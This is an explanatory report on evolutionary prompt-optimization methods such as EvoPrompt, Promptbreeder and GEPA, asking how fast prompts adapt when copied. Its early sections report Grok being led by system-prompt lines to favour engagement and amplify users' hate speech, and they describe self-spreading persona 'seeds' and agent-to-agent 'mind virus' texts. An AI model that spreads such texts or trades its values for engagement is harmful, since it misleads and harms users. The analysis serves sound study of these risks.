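# Evolutionary prompt optimization as evidence about how fast prompts can adapt

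## What is evolutionary prompt optimization, and why compare it with prompts that people pass on?

Evolutionary prompt optimization improves the instructions that people give to a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. A program starts with a few versions of an instruction, has a language model rewrite them, scores every version on a test, keeps the best scorers and repeats the process. In terms borrowed from biology, each version is a variant, its score is its fitness, and one round of rewriting and selection is a generation. *MOPrompt* (2025), which presents one such program, gives the standard definitions of the two operations that make new variants. Mutation introduces small random changes, and crossover combines two parents into a child. When a language model does the rewriting, the changes are no longer random. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern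 Agentic Systems* (2026) credits a program called EvoPrompt with pioneering this use of a language model, and rates the results far above those of random edits to single characters.

The practical motive for evolutionary prompt optimization is to save labour. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), most AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a file system or a web browser) run on settings that are written by hand and stay fixed after release. Revising those settings by hand is slow.

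Prompts also change without such a program. People find a prompt on a forum, paste it into their own chat, change a line and post the result. AI agents send one another messages that the recipients repeat to others. Nobody scores these prompts, and the versions still circulating after a month are the ones that somebody copied. This copying is hard to observe because it leaves hardly any record. Deliberate search does record its scores and rounds, and the reason to compare the two is that those records might put a limit on how fast copied prompts can adapt.

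### Prompts, system prompts and personas

A prompt is text given to a language model that shapes what it does. It may be a question, an instruction, a few worked examples or a page describing a character. A system prompt comes before the whole conversation. The company that runs a chatbot usually writes it, and users often never see it.

A few sentences can matter a great deal because, at each step, these models compute a probability for every possible next piece of text given all the text so far, including the prompt. Changing the prompt changes those probabilities but leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, as they were. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this conditioning, as in probability theory. They give the example of a model that has learned only to continue documents. It can serve as a rough assistant if fourteen sample conversations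 with a helpful assistant are placed before the user's question, because the most likely continuation is then another helpful answer.

A persona is a stable character that a model plays. In Marks and colleagues' account, a model that learns to predict novels, speeches and forum threads has to learn what many different characters would say next. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default, but text can still shift the model towards another character. Marks and colleagues cite work which found that system prompts and further training both shift the same internal patterns for traits such as sycophancy. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, but a prompt can change the character the model plays either way.

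In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's company, had trouble with Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. An update on the night of July 7 brought discarded instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team then experimented to find which instructions had caused the behaviour and settled on three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok to be blunt without fear of giving offence, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None was an instruction to write anything hateful, but by the company's own account they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its usual values and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told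 Fortune (2025) more generally that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

### How a text can evolve

The usual account of what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, reduces it to three core conditions, none of which requires genes. Members of the population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differences in reproduction).

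Suppose people share the prompt "Explain this as if to a tired friend." A user adds "and end with one question", so two versions now circulate, which is variation. People who paste the longer version mostly keep the extra words, which is inheritance. Suppose also that each copy of the short version leads on average to two new copies, and each copy of the long version to three. If the two start out equally common, the long one makes up 60% of the new copies after one round and about 88% after five, whether or not anyone wants or notices the change.

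Godfrey-Smith treats the conditions broadly, which makes them easier to apply to prompts. Copies need not be exact, and variation need not be random. A rewrite that a person or a model made on purpose still counts, though selection then explains less of the result. Biological theory also makes no important distinction between natural and artificial selection, so the same description can apply to a search program and to a forum full of users.

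How soon a type reproduces matters as well as how many offspring it leaves. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members each leave two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. The fast type doubles every day, while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) per day, so the fast type takes over even though its members have no more offspring. In the same way, a prompt that people repost the same evening can crowd out one that they repost a week later.

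The three conditions can also all hold on average without producing any change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes this problem, which the philosopher Samir Okasha identified. Suppose that some prompts with the extra question are copied often, but without the question, while others with the question are copied faithfully but rarely. Prompts with the question then leave more copies on average, and their copies resemble them on average, yet the question need not spread. To fix this, Okasha requires that the number of copies a text leaves rise with the average presence of the trait *in those copies*. For a prompt, that means people have to copy it often and keep the part that works when they do.

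### Three cases

Selection is clearest in the search program, which selects the prompt variants that survive. Fitness is a test score, such as the share of arithmetic problems that a model solves under a given prompt.

In another case AI agents pass text to each other. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, built a chain in which two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose all memory of the conversation except what they wrote into their files. An agent that now carries the text goes on to meet a fresh one. Each such passing is a hop, and fitness is spread: a text does well if the next agent takes it up and hands it on. (The researchers also used an evolutionary search to write the texts they started with, so their work belongs partly to the first case.)

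People also copy prompts they like. Much of the current interest comes from the "seed", a short text that users share to call up a particular persona in another chat or another model. Lopez (2025) described seeds in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, drawing on posts from Reddit and other sites. A seed's fitness is the number of copies people make, whatever their reasons. The text is what spreads, and the persona appears when a model runs on it. Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, compares the persona to a symptom and concludes that a sincerely friendly persona can belong to a text whose spread harms its users.

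The difference between an optimization program and people who pass prompts on resembles one that Darwin drew between two kinds of breeder. In *On the Origin of Species*, he contrasts the breeder who selects methodically to produce a new strain with the man who keeps pointers and breeds from his best dogs. The second man has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed", but Darwin thought he would alter it anyway over centuries, and called this process unconscious selection. A user who reposts a favourite prompt is much like the second man.

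### What "drift" can mean

It is tempting to say that prompts which nobody steers undergo "undirected drift". The phrase runs together three processes with quite different consequences.

One is chance. Suppose the two versions of the tired-friend prompt are equally appealing and only twelve people repost one. The split may well be eight to four, and the next round starts from that split. Biologists call this kind of change drift when luck alone makes a variant common or rare, with no consistent direction.

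Transmission bias does have a direction. Copiers rewrite a text towards what they find natural, and if they share the same habits, the rewrites add up. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of English words in Hawaiian, where b and f regularly become p, and r becomes l. Hawaiian speakers fit each word to the sounds of their language rather than choosing among rival pronunciations. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar "telephone" effect in their chains of agents. Each agent put the message in its own words, and the message often moved towards something the agents found more palatable. One text began by arguing for American dominance and, after being passed on several times, became a remark about depending on a certain type of processor and operating system.

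The third process is undirected selection, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of what they say, without anyone intending that result. Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, looked for selection in four groups of eight people playing a communication game. For most of the data, chance drift plus selection explained the players' choices better than drift alone. In the best-fitting model, players kept the signs they already used unless they came across a better one.

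Sources use the term "transmission bias" differently, which can confuse anyone who reads further. Okasha uses it, as above, for change that happens while something is being passed on, but Acerbi and colleagues use it for a form of selection and call the reshaping of items "convergent transformation".

Of the three processes, only undirected selection tends to make a prompt better at spreading. Chance is as likely to favour a worse spreader as a better one. Transmission bias shifts a prompt towards the copiers' habits, and the result may spread well or badly. The American-dominance text lost its politics as it was copied, which no one who wanted to spread those politics would have chosen.

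Selection and transmission bias are hard to tell apart by watching what spreads. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population in which everyone holds a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. In each round, every member copies the holder of the highest value with probability *s*, and otherwise copies a random member, then alters the copied value slightly. A separate setting makes those alterations tend upwards. Raising *s* produces selection, and raising the other setting produces what this report calls transmission bias. Either one alone carries the population to the top of the scale, so the spread of a word, tool or story does not prove selection. Mesoudi cites a study that attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs in English to selection, although its evidence was a rise in frequency that either process could have produced. Counting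 the chats that contain a given persona would likewise not show which process spread it.

Both processes can also run at once. In the hop experiments that tracked how the message changed, Papadopoulos and colleagues let a chain continue as long as an agent's files contained text likely to spread further, whether or not the original message had survived. The agents' rewording could therefore erode the message, while versions that no longer prompted agents to pass them on dropped out. In some chains, the text kept spreading as well as before even after losing most of its original content.

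### Why the speed matters

The worry is that personas that users spread might become more persuasive or more manipulative with each round of copying. In *Selection Pressures on LM Personas*, Douglas (2025) expects selection pressure to favour characters that are "unusually vocal, provocative, and good at persisting".

The danger of such a change depends partly on how fast it could happen. Prompts should adapt no faster when people or agents pass them on than when deliberate search improves them, because deliberate search selects harder and with less noise than casual copying. It selects harder because it discards most variants in every generation and keeps only the top scorers. It selects with less noise because every variant faces the same kind of test, whereas people copy a text for many different reasons and seldom see the alternatives.

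Nobody has yet tested this argument. A fair test would start both processes from the same prompts and measure both speeds in the same unit, such as improvement per generation or per day. The argument also assumes that a search program's scoring criteria are similar enough to what makes people copy a text that one speed can bound the other. This assumption is open to dispute.

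## How does an evolutionary prompt search work?

Most programs that evolve prompts share one loop:

```
score every starting prompt on a set of test questions
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose one or more parents from the pool
    have a language model write a changed version
    score the changed version
    decide which prompts stay in the pool
return the prompt with the best score
```

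The programs differ in how they choose parents, what they give the rewriting model as input, and which prompts they discard. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder established the method in 2023. GEPA changed the input to the rewriting model in 2025, and several 2026 studies build on it.

### EvoPrompt

The genetic algorithm, a search method from the 1970s, treats candidate solutions as strings of genes. It normally changes each element of a string independently, which turns a prompt into broken sentences. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the algorithm but uses a language model to make the changes, so every new prompt is still readable text.

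The population holds ten prompts, some written by people and some by a model. Each has a test score *s*. To make a new prompt, the program draws two parents, and its chance of drawing prompt *i* is

*p_i* = *s_i* / Σ *s_j*

where the sum runs over the whole population. This rule goes by the name of roulette-wheel selection, because each prompt gets a slice of the wheel in proportion to its score. The program then instructs GPT-3.5 to cross the two parents and to mutate the result. It makes ten children this way, scores them, puts them together with the ten existing prompts and keeps the best ten of the twenty. After ten rounds it returns the top scorer.

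One generation with a population of four shows the arithmetic. Suppose the task is to label customers' messages as complaints or questions, and the prompts have these invented scores:

| Prompt | Score | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Is this message a complaint or a question?" | 70 | 35% |
| B. "Read the message and decide what the customer wants." | 60 | 30% |
| C. "Label the message." | 40 | 20% |
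| D. "You work in a shop. Sort this." | 30 | 15% |

The wheel picks A and B. Crossover combines them into "Read the message and decide whether it is a complaint or a question." Mutation turns that into "Read the whole message, then decide whether the customer is complaining or asking", which scores 75. Three more pairs of parents produce children that score 65, 55 and 35. The eight scores are now 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 40, 35 and 30. The top four survive (A, B and two of the children), raising the population's average from 50 to 67.5.

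That rise of 17.5 points has three parts. The wheel is more likely to pick high-scoring prompts, so a drawn parent scores 55 on average, 5 points above the population average. The children average 57.5, so rewriting added another 2.5. Cutting the eight prompts to four added the remaining 10. Selection accounts for most of the rise, though arguably only because of the scores I made up. A better rewriting model might have produced four children that all scored 80.

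The wheel matters less when scores are close. Prompts that score 72, 70, 66 and 62 have chances between 23% and 27%, so the choice is almost random. This may be why Guo and colleagues lost little when they chose parents at random. The average over two tasks was 47.50, against 48.17 with the wheel. Both versions kept only the best ten prompts. *BiomedXPro* (2025), which evolves prompts for diagnosis from medical images, reports a clearer difference. Random choice made progress erratic, and always choosing the top scorers made the search settle too early on a mediocre solution.

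Guo and colleagues also built a version based on differential evolution, a method for solutions that are lists of numbers. The method multiplies the difference between two random solutions, *b* and *c*, by a factor *F* and adds the result to a third solution, *a*, to get *y* = *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*). It then mixes *y* with an existing solution *x* and replaces *x* with the mixture only if the mixture is better.

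Sentences can't be subtracted from one another as numbers can, so the program instructs the language model to carry out each step. The model finds the parts where two random prompts differ, changes those parts, works them into the best prompt so far, and crosses the result with the prompt that is up for replacement. It keeps the wording the two random prompts share because wording found in two surviving prompts probably helps. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, this version reached 75.55% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.87% when the model could change all the wording, and to 69.82% when a random prompt replaced the best one.

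### Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt's instructions for rewriting never change. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let those instructions evolve too. Each of the 50 members of their population consists of two task prompts, one to produce the working and one to extract the answer, together with a mutation prompt that tells the model how to rewrite them. A rewrite follows the formula

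P′ = LLM(M + P)

where P is the task prompt, M is the mutation prompt and the plus sign means joining the two texts. P might be "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", and M might be "Make a variant of the prompt."

The mutation prompt changes in the same way, M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is a fixed request to summarize and improve the instruction that follows. The program doesn't score mutation prompts separately. It immediately applies the new one to a task prompt, and keeps it if the task prompt paired with it wins.

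The program pairs the 50 prompts in the population at random and scores each on a batch of 100 training questions. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it replaces the loser. A generation consists of 25 such contests, and a run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations. A win by one question counts the same as a win by fifty. Luck decides many close contests, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% will often score four or five points too high or too low on 100 questions.

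The tournament rule also limits how fast a successful prompt can spread. A winner leaves two descendants and a loser none, so a family of prompts can at most double in each generation. Growth slows as members of the family start to compete against each other. A family that beat every outsider would grow from one member to nearly all 50 prompts in about eight generations, well within a normal run, leaving little variety in the population. Fernando and colleagues added countermeasures for runs that got stuck, such as lowering the fitness of prompts that resemble others.

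For each rewrite, the program picks one of nine mutation operators at random. Some have the model write a new prompt from the problem description alone. Others show the model a list of the current population, or the past winners in one line of descent. One gives the model a worked solution that reached the right answer and has it infer the instruction.

The success of these operators varied widely on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The best one writes a new mutation prompt from scratch and then applies it, and 42% of its children beat their parents. The figure was 12% for direct rewriting and 6.3% for working backwards from a solution. With every operator, most children were no better than their parents, and the tournament had to remove them.

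In some runs, the program evolved worked examples as well as instructions, and the examples determined most of the score. Because the instructions hardly affected fitness, they changed in a way close to genetic drift and often turned into nonsense. In one set evolved for arithmetic problems, the first prompt was just a pair of dates.

Fitness can include more than a test score. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models* (Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown, 2025) used the same kind of tournament for questions about images, but a quarter of each prompt's fitness came from a language model's rating of how sensible the prompt was. Such a search selects partly for wording that a model rates highly, whether or not that wording improves the answers.

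### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, evolve the prompts of whole systems, in which one prompt might write search queries and another might summarize the results. The program starts from a single simple version of the system and repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Run it on three training tasks and save the transcripts, including the reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
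3. Show these records and the current prompt to a language model, and ask for a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score does not improve.
5. Otherwise score it on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

In step 3, the model is told to look for specialized facts in the records and write them into the prompt, because the assistant may not have them later. This makes the prompts longer. One began as a single line that asked for a search query, given a question and a summary of earlier results. The evolved version runs to about a page and includes advice that random edits would hardly ever produce. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

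The extra length seems to be useful. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reran the program with a limit of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) on the rewriting model's output. The limit cut off 61 proposals, and the program accepted none of them. However, a prompt that stops mid-sentence might fail for that reason alone.

GEPA also chooses parents in a new way. For each validation task, it finds the prompts with the best score. From this group, it removes any prompt if another scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier. GEPA then draws a parent from them at random, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best.

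An invented example with three prompts and four tasks shows why this preserves diversity:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | failed | 75% |
| B | solved | solved | failed | failed | 50% |
| C | failed | failed | failed | solved | 25% |

A program that kept only the two prompts with the best average scores would delete C, the only prompt known to solve task 4. GEPA picks A as a parent 75% of the time and C 25% of the time. It never picks B, because A solves every task that B solves. *AdaGEPA* (2026) makes clear that B still stays in the pool.

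Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B. Drawing parents from the frontier raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always rewriting the current best prompt and 5.11 for keeping a pool of the top four. In one run, the search that always rewrote the best prompt found a better one at the first step, then used up its budget on failed attempts to improve it. Stricter selection can therefore slow a search, which weakens one reason to expect deliberate search to outpace casual copying.

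GEPA can also combine prompts from two lines of descent, taking one component's prompt from one line and another component's prompt from the other. This crossover contributes little directly. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* found that on a Qwen model, a step of rewriting from transcripts raised the validation score about ten times as much as a step of crossover, and that on a GPT model, crossover slightly lowered the score.

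### What the rewriting model has to go on

In the standard picture of biological evolution, mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. A prompt search can work the same way. The program in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deletes random tokens from a prompt and keeps the versions that score well, so only selection directs the search. The resulting prompts look like gibberish, yet on several tasks they match or beat those produced by the best automatic methods.

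EvoPrompt's mutations are only partly blind. The model that rewrites the prompts is not given any scores, but the wording of the parent prompts reveals the task, and the model was trained on many instructions, so its rewrites tend to be plausible.

Other programs also give the model information about scores. OPRO, a 2023 program described in *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Promptbreeder's designers tried something similar, but their model did not seem to understand the numbers and copied prompts from the list, so they settled for showing prompts in order of fitness.

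GEPA's transcripts are more useful than scores alone because they contain evidence of why a prompt failed. If the assistant searched for the wrong place, the model can see that in the transcript and get an idea of what to change, which it couldn't get from a score of 40%. A related program, SkillOpt, also keeps a record of rejected edits to discourage the model from proposing them again, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

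The choice of rewriting model can considerably change the speed of a search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models in this role in evolutionary searches, with 72,000 candidate solutions across eight tasks, and found large differences between them. Some smaller or cheaper models did better than stronger ones because they refined existing solutions more reliably.

A well-informed model may also keep returning to the ideas it favours. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found this in a search for neural network designs, not prompts. When the program left less of the planning to the language model, early progress was slower but the final results were better.

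### How much of the improvement comes from rewriting?

A prompt might improve even without selection if the rewriting model supplies good ideas. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a prompt ten times in a row. In one condition, they accepted every rewrite. In another, the model wrote three versions at each step, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions.

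Just rewording the prompt did not significantly improve performance, even with the validation step. Asking the model to improve the prompt, without showing it any data, helped on graduate-level science questions and an arithmetic task, but not on a logic puzzle about who is lying. Feedback on actual answers usually helped more. Choosing the best of three versions brought no significant further gain in the main comparison, but this is weak evidence against selection because Melcer and colleagues ran only five trials of each validated condition, too few to detect a modest effect.

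They also gave the rewriting model false answers to the training questions, and the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse. They attribute this to the model mostly adding general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to fit the limit. It can give such advice even when the answers it was given are wrong.

Selection matters more on some tasks than on others. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a random walk through successive rewrites often found a prompt that beat the original on development questions. The random walk failed on tasks such as summarization, where a prompt has to balance brevity, tone and content, but a search that kept the best candidates at each step continued to find better prompts.

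Zhou and Cheng's experiments allow a rough comparison of how much testing proposals and showing the model failed answers each contribute. They ran a search modelled on GEPA for 20 rounds on five sets of questions. When the rewriting model saw only the current prompt and a task description, and its proposals had no preliminary test, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average. The gain was about 4.5 points when the program wrote five such proposals and advanced one only if it beat its parent prompt on three sample questions. With the same test, the gain was 8.0 points when the model was shown only failed answers.

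Information about failures thus seems to add about as much as the extra selection did, but most of that advantage comes from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four sets, rewriting from failures raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points, and the uninformed version with the test raised it by 2.5. Zhou and Cheng ran each combination only once, so differences this small may be noise.

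Failed cases seem to be more useful than successes for improving a prompt. *STEVE* (2026) reports that rewriting a prompt once from failed cases raised accuracy, while rewriting it once from correct answers sharply lowered it. Many rounds on hard cases alone eventually did harm too, because the prompt overfitted to those cases.

The comparison with prompts that spread by copying therefore depends on how the prompts are rewritten, as well as on how strongly they are selected. A user who sees a prompt fail and fixes the line responsible does by hand what GEPA's rewriting model does, and can improve the prompt without testing variants against each other. An agent that only rewords a message is closer to Melcer and colleagues' plain rewording, which improved nothing.

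## How fast do prompts improve under deliberate selection?

On a task with a clear score and a poor starting prompt, a prompt-search program can find much of the available improvement within a few hundred rollouts (complete runs of a model on one task), which takes minutes or hours and costs a few dollars. On other tasks, the same program finds nothing useful even when given three days.

Generations are a natural unit for comparing a search with copying, because each act of copying is also a generation. They work poorly for comparing searches with each other, since a generation of Promptbreeder took thousands of rollouts and a step of GEPA can take six. Counting rollouts allows that comparison, but it doesn't measure how long a search takes, which also depends on the hardware and the length of the answers.

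### Counting in rollouts

The 2023 programs needed a lot of testing. Promptbreeder used 5,000 rollouts per generation, so a typical run took 100,000 to 150,000. EvoPrompt tried about 100 new prompts per run and scored each on a set of development questions.

GEPA needs less testing, probably because its rewriting model reads transcripts of failures. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's parameters. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored above the group's average. Both methods worked on Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task, and GEPA had far fewer:

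| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about the output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating a task without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
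| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA found its best IFBench prompt quickly, after 678 rollouts, or about a thirty-fifth of GRPO's budget. But that prompt scored only 1.7 points above the starting prompt, while GRPO finished a point below the starting score. HotpotQA is a better example of what the method can do, since GEPA gained 20 points there, compared with one for GRPO.

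GEPA matched GRPO's best score on the validation questions for all six tasks after 243 to 1,179 rollouts. But GRPO still finished six points ahead on the AIME test questions.

A run of 24,000 rollouts is also short for reinforcement learning, where other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model for longer. At predicting the output of code, an evolved prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%. Reinforcement learning took longer to produce its gains but reached 41.4% after 1,100 steps, or roughly 280,000 rollouts.

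GEPA uses most of its rollouts to check candidates. The first test of a proposal takes only six rollouts, but a proposal that passes must then run on the whole validation set. If that set has 300 tasks, scoring the starting prompt takes 300 rollouts and each accepted revision takes 306, so 678 rollouts would be enough for the starting prompt, one accepted revision and 12 rejected ones.

GEPA reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 rollouts, counting only those on training tasks, which supply the transcripts and the first test. On one task, it matched GRPO's best validation score after six training rollouts, the number needed for a single proposal.

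Prompts can improve a lot in very few generations. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) limited each search to 500 calls to the model whose prompt it was improving, and the searches tried between one and ten distinct prompts. On HotpotQA, GEPA still raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.3% to 53.6%.

### Minutes and dollars

Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA repeatedly during training, so the length of one search can be estimated from the training times. On the code task, a training step took 163 seconds without prompt search. It took 329 seconds on average with a search every six steps, and 249 seconds with one every twelve. In both cases, each search added about 17 minutes and used roughly 700 rollouts. The rewriting model cost less than $10 for a whole training run, which included many searches.

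Searches in other studies cost similar amounts. Han and Kim spent $88.11 on 54 searches and all the related testing, or less than $2 a search. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues spent around $800 on 141 searches and their evaluation, or under $6 a search, in their study of chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026).

Long answers make a search much slower. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes system prompts, and scored 16 new prompts at each step. Scoring them took about 1,400 seconds per step on three specialized processors, even with only two answers per question. Its three-day budget would allow at most about 185 steps.

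### Early jumps and a plateau

The typical learning curve has a few large jumps near the start and then flattens. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' searches on PUPA, the best prompt was the eleventh that the program added to its pool. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) evolved only the prompt of DeepSeek-v3.1, a far larger model, and also saw fast early progress followed by a plateau.

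An early revision can gain many points at once by adding a missing fact about the task, such as the form the answer should take, but the search can add that fact only once. Later revisions have to deal with mistakes that the model makes even with the right instructions, and adding more instructions may not help with those. Zhang and colleagues similarly hypothesize, based partly on reading the evolved prompts, that prompts suit knowledge that can be put into words, while training suits skill that comes from practice.

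An experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows the early advantage. The untrained model almost never succeeded at the task, which was to find a path between two labelled points in a network. Reinforcement learning stayed near zero for about 250 steps because it works by reinforcing successful answers, and there were almost none. When the researchers added prompt search, the score began to rise at around step 50. The search program received textual feedback on where each path went wrong, and could add that information to the prompt before the model had solved many problems.

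### Evolving prompts while the model trains

Since the two methods have different strengths, several 2026 projects combine them. Zhang and colleagues' E-SPL evolves system prompts during reinforcement learning, mostly reusing rollouts from the training. In each round, the same model attempts the same problems under several system prompts. E-SPL ranks the prompts, updates a running skill rating for each, and has a language model revise the top-ranked one. It needs ratings because the model keeps changing, so a score of 60% in one round is not comparable with 60% in a later one.

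The largest gain came when the model was trained on past AIME problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a harder set. Accuracy was 38.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 45.1% with E-SPL. E-SPL improved accuracy by 4.3 and 2.7 points on two other mathematics tests. On the two tests where Zhang and colleagues compared E-SPL with a version of GRPO that used the same amount of computing, E-SPL still did better, so extra computing does not seem to explain the result.

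Evolving prompts alone did better than reinforcement learning alone on two of the three mathematics tests, but much worse on questions that required a search engine, where it scored 34.0% against 44.2%. Combining the two methods raised the score to 48.6%.

Tiwari and colleagues alternate between reinforcement learning and prompt evolution, running a GEPA search every few training steps. The combination reached the peak accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. Even counting GEPA's own rollouts, it used 51% fewer rollouts on two tasks and 16% fewer on mathematics. On a hard version of HoVer, the trained model with its original prompt scored 11.6%, the untrained model with the evolved prompt scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all the gain came from the training.

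These results make it hard to give a single figure for the speed of prompt search. A prompt that evolves alongside a model can keep contributing after a search against a fixed model would have stalled, but part of the speed then comes from changing the model, which people who copy prompts into a public chatbot cannot do.

### How often does the search fail?

The October 2026 chess study gives the broadest evidence of failure. Lesort and colleagues started every search from the same one-line instruction to find the best move. They ran six search programs on eight models, three times each, using 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for the final test.

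GEPA raised mean accuracy for six of the eight models. The gains were small, the largest being from 7.3% to 9.3%, and only three were statistically significant. For GPT-5.6 Luna, every program either lowered the mean or kept the original prompt. Across the study, however, 14 of the 43 combinations of model and program that produced new prompts showed a significant improvement, more than the two or so expected by chance.

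BRS (BootstrapRandomSearch), one of the simpler programs, adds worked examples to the prompt and leaves the instruction unchanged. It runs the model on training puzzles and uses the ones the model solved as the examples. It then scores the prompt with random sets of these examples and keeps the best set. BRS gained about 0.9 points on average over the eight models, the same as GEPA.

The results for individual models suggest that reading transcripts and diagnosing mistakes, as GEPA does, adds something beyond random variation plus a test. Nearly all of BRS's average gain came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which improved by 6.9 points. Across the other seven models, BRS gained about 0.1 points on average and GEPA gained 0.9.

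Random search may account for little of the gain, even on Flash Lite. A still simpler program, which adds solved examples without comparing different sets, raised that model's accuracy by 6.1 points. Apparently, simply having solved examples helped. The kind of text a program can add may therefore matter more than how well it revises that text. Lesort and colleagues also ran each program with its recommended settings, not with equal budgets, so the equal averages do not imply equal speed.

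### When is there anything to select?

Gao and colleagues asked why prompt search improves results on some tasks but not others. With a small Qwen model, GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, and their own reinforcement-learning method raised it to 39.5%. On AIME 2025, the model started at 47.0% and scored 46.9% with GEPA's prompt and 47.2% with their method.

Agrawal and colleagues did find gains on AIME 2025: 4.7 points for Qwen3 8B and 10 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. The exam has only 30 problems, so the smaller gain amounts to about one and a half problems. Gao and colleagues averaged 64 attempts per problem, which makes their null result more precise for the model they tested. The ten-point gain is harder to dismiss, and whether optimization helps may depend on the model.

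Their explanation starts from the variation in scores. Suppose a program tests *N* system prompts on one question and has the model answer *M* times under each. If *p_n* is the true success rate under prompt *n*, and *p̄* is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores is

((*N* − 1) / *N*²) Σ *p_n*(1 − *p_n*) / *M* + (1 / *N*) Σ (*p_n* − *p̄*)²

The first term comes from luck in the individual answers and shrinks as *M* grows, while the second comes from real differences between the prompts. Selection can work only on those differences, which are hard to detect when the first term is much larger than the second.

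If two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 70%, the standard error of the measured difference equals the true difference at about 12 answers per prompt, so a modest test has a fair chance of finding the better one. With rates of 50% and 52%, reaching that point takes about 1,250 answers per prompt. IFBench resembles the first case, because a system prompt can greatly affect whether the model obeys a formatting rule. AIME resembles the second case, with only small differences between prompts.

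Adding more questions does not necessarily make it easier to tell which prompt is better. It reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but if one prompt suits geometry and another suits algebra, it also brings their averages closer together. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of AIME questions on which the candidate prompts differed most. Training on the best pair raised accuracy on the following year's exam, AIME 2025, to 54.0%, and a second pair gave 50.1%. Training on a single question was unreliable, and the two questions they tried gave 47.8% and 45.0%.

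On IFBench, by contrast, cutting the training set from 64 questions to 16, 4 or 1 made the result steadily worse. The same system prompts tended to do well on all 64 questions. A smaller set helps only when a larger one would cancel out the differences between prompts that the search relies on.

### Edits that help one task and hurt another

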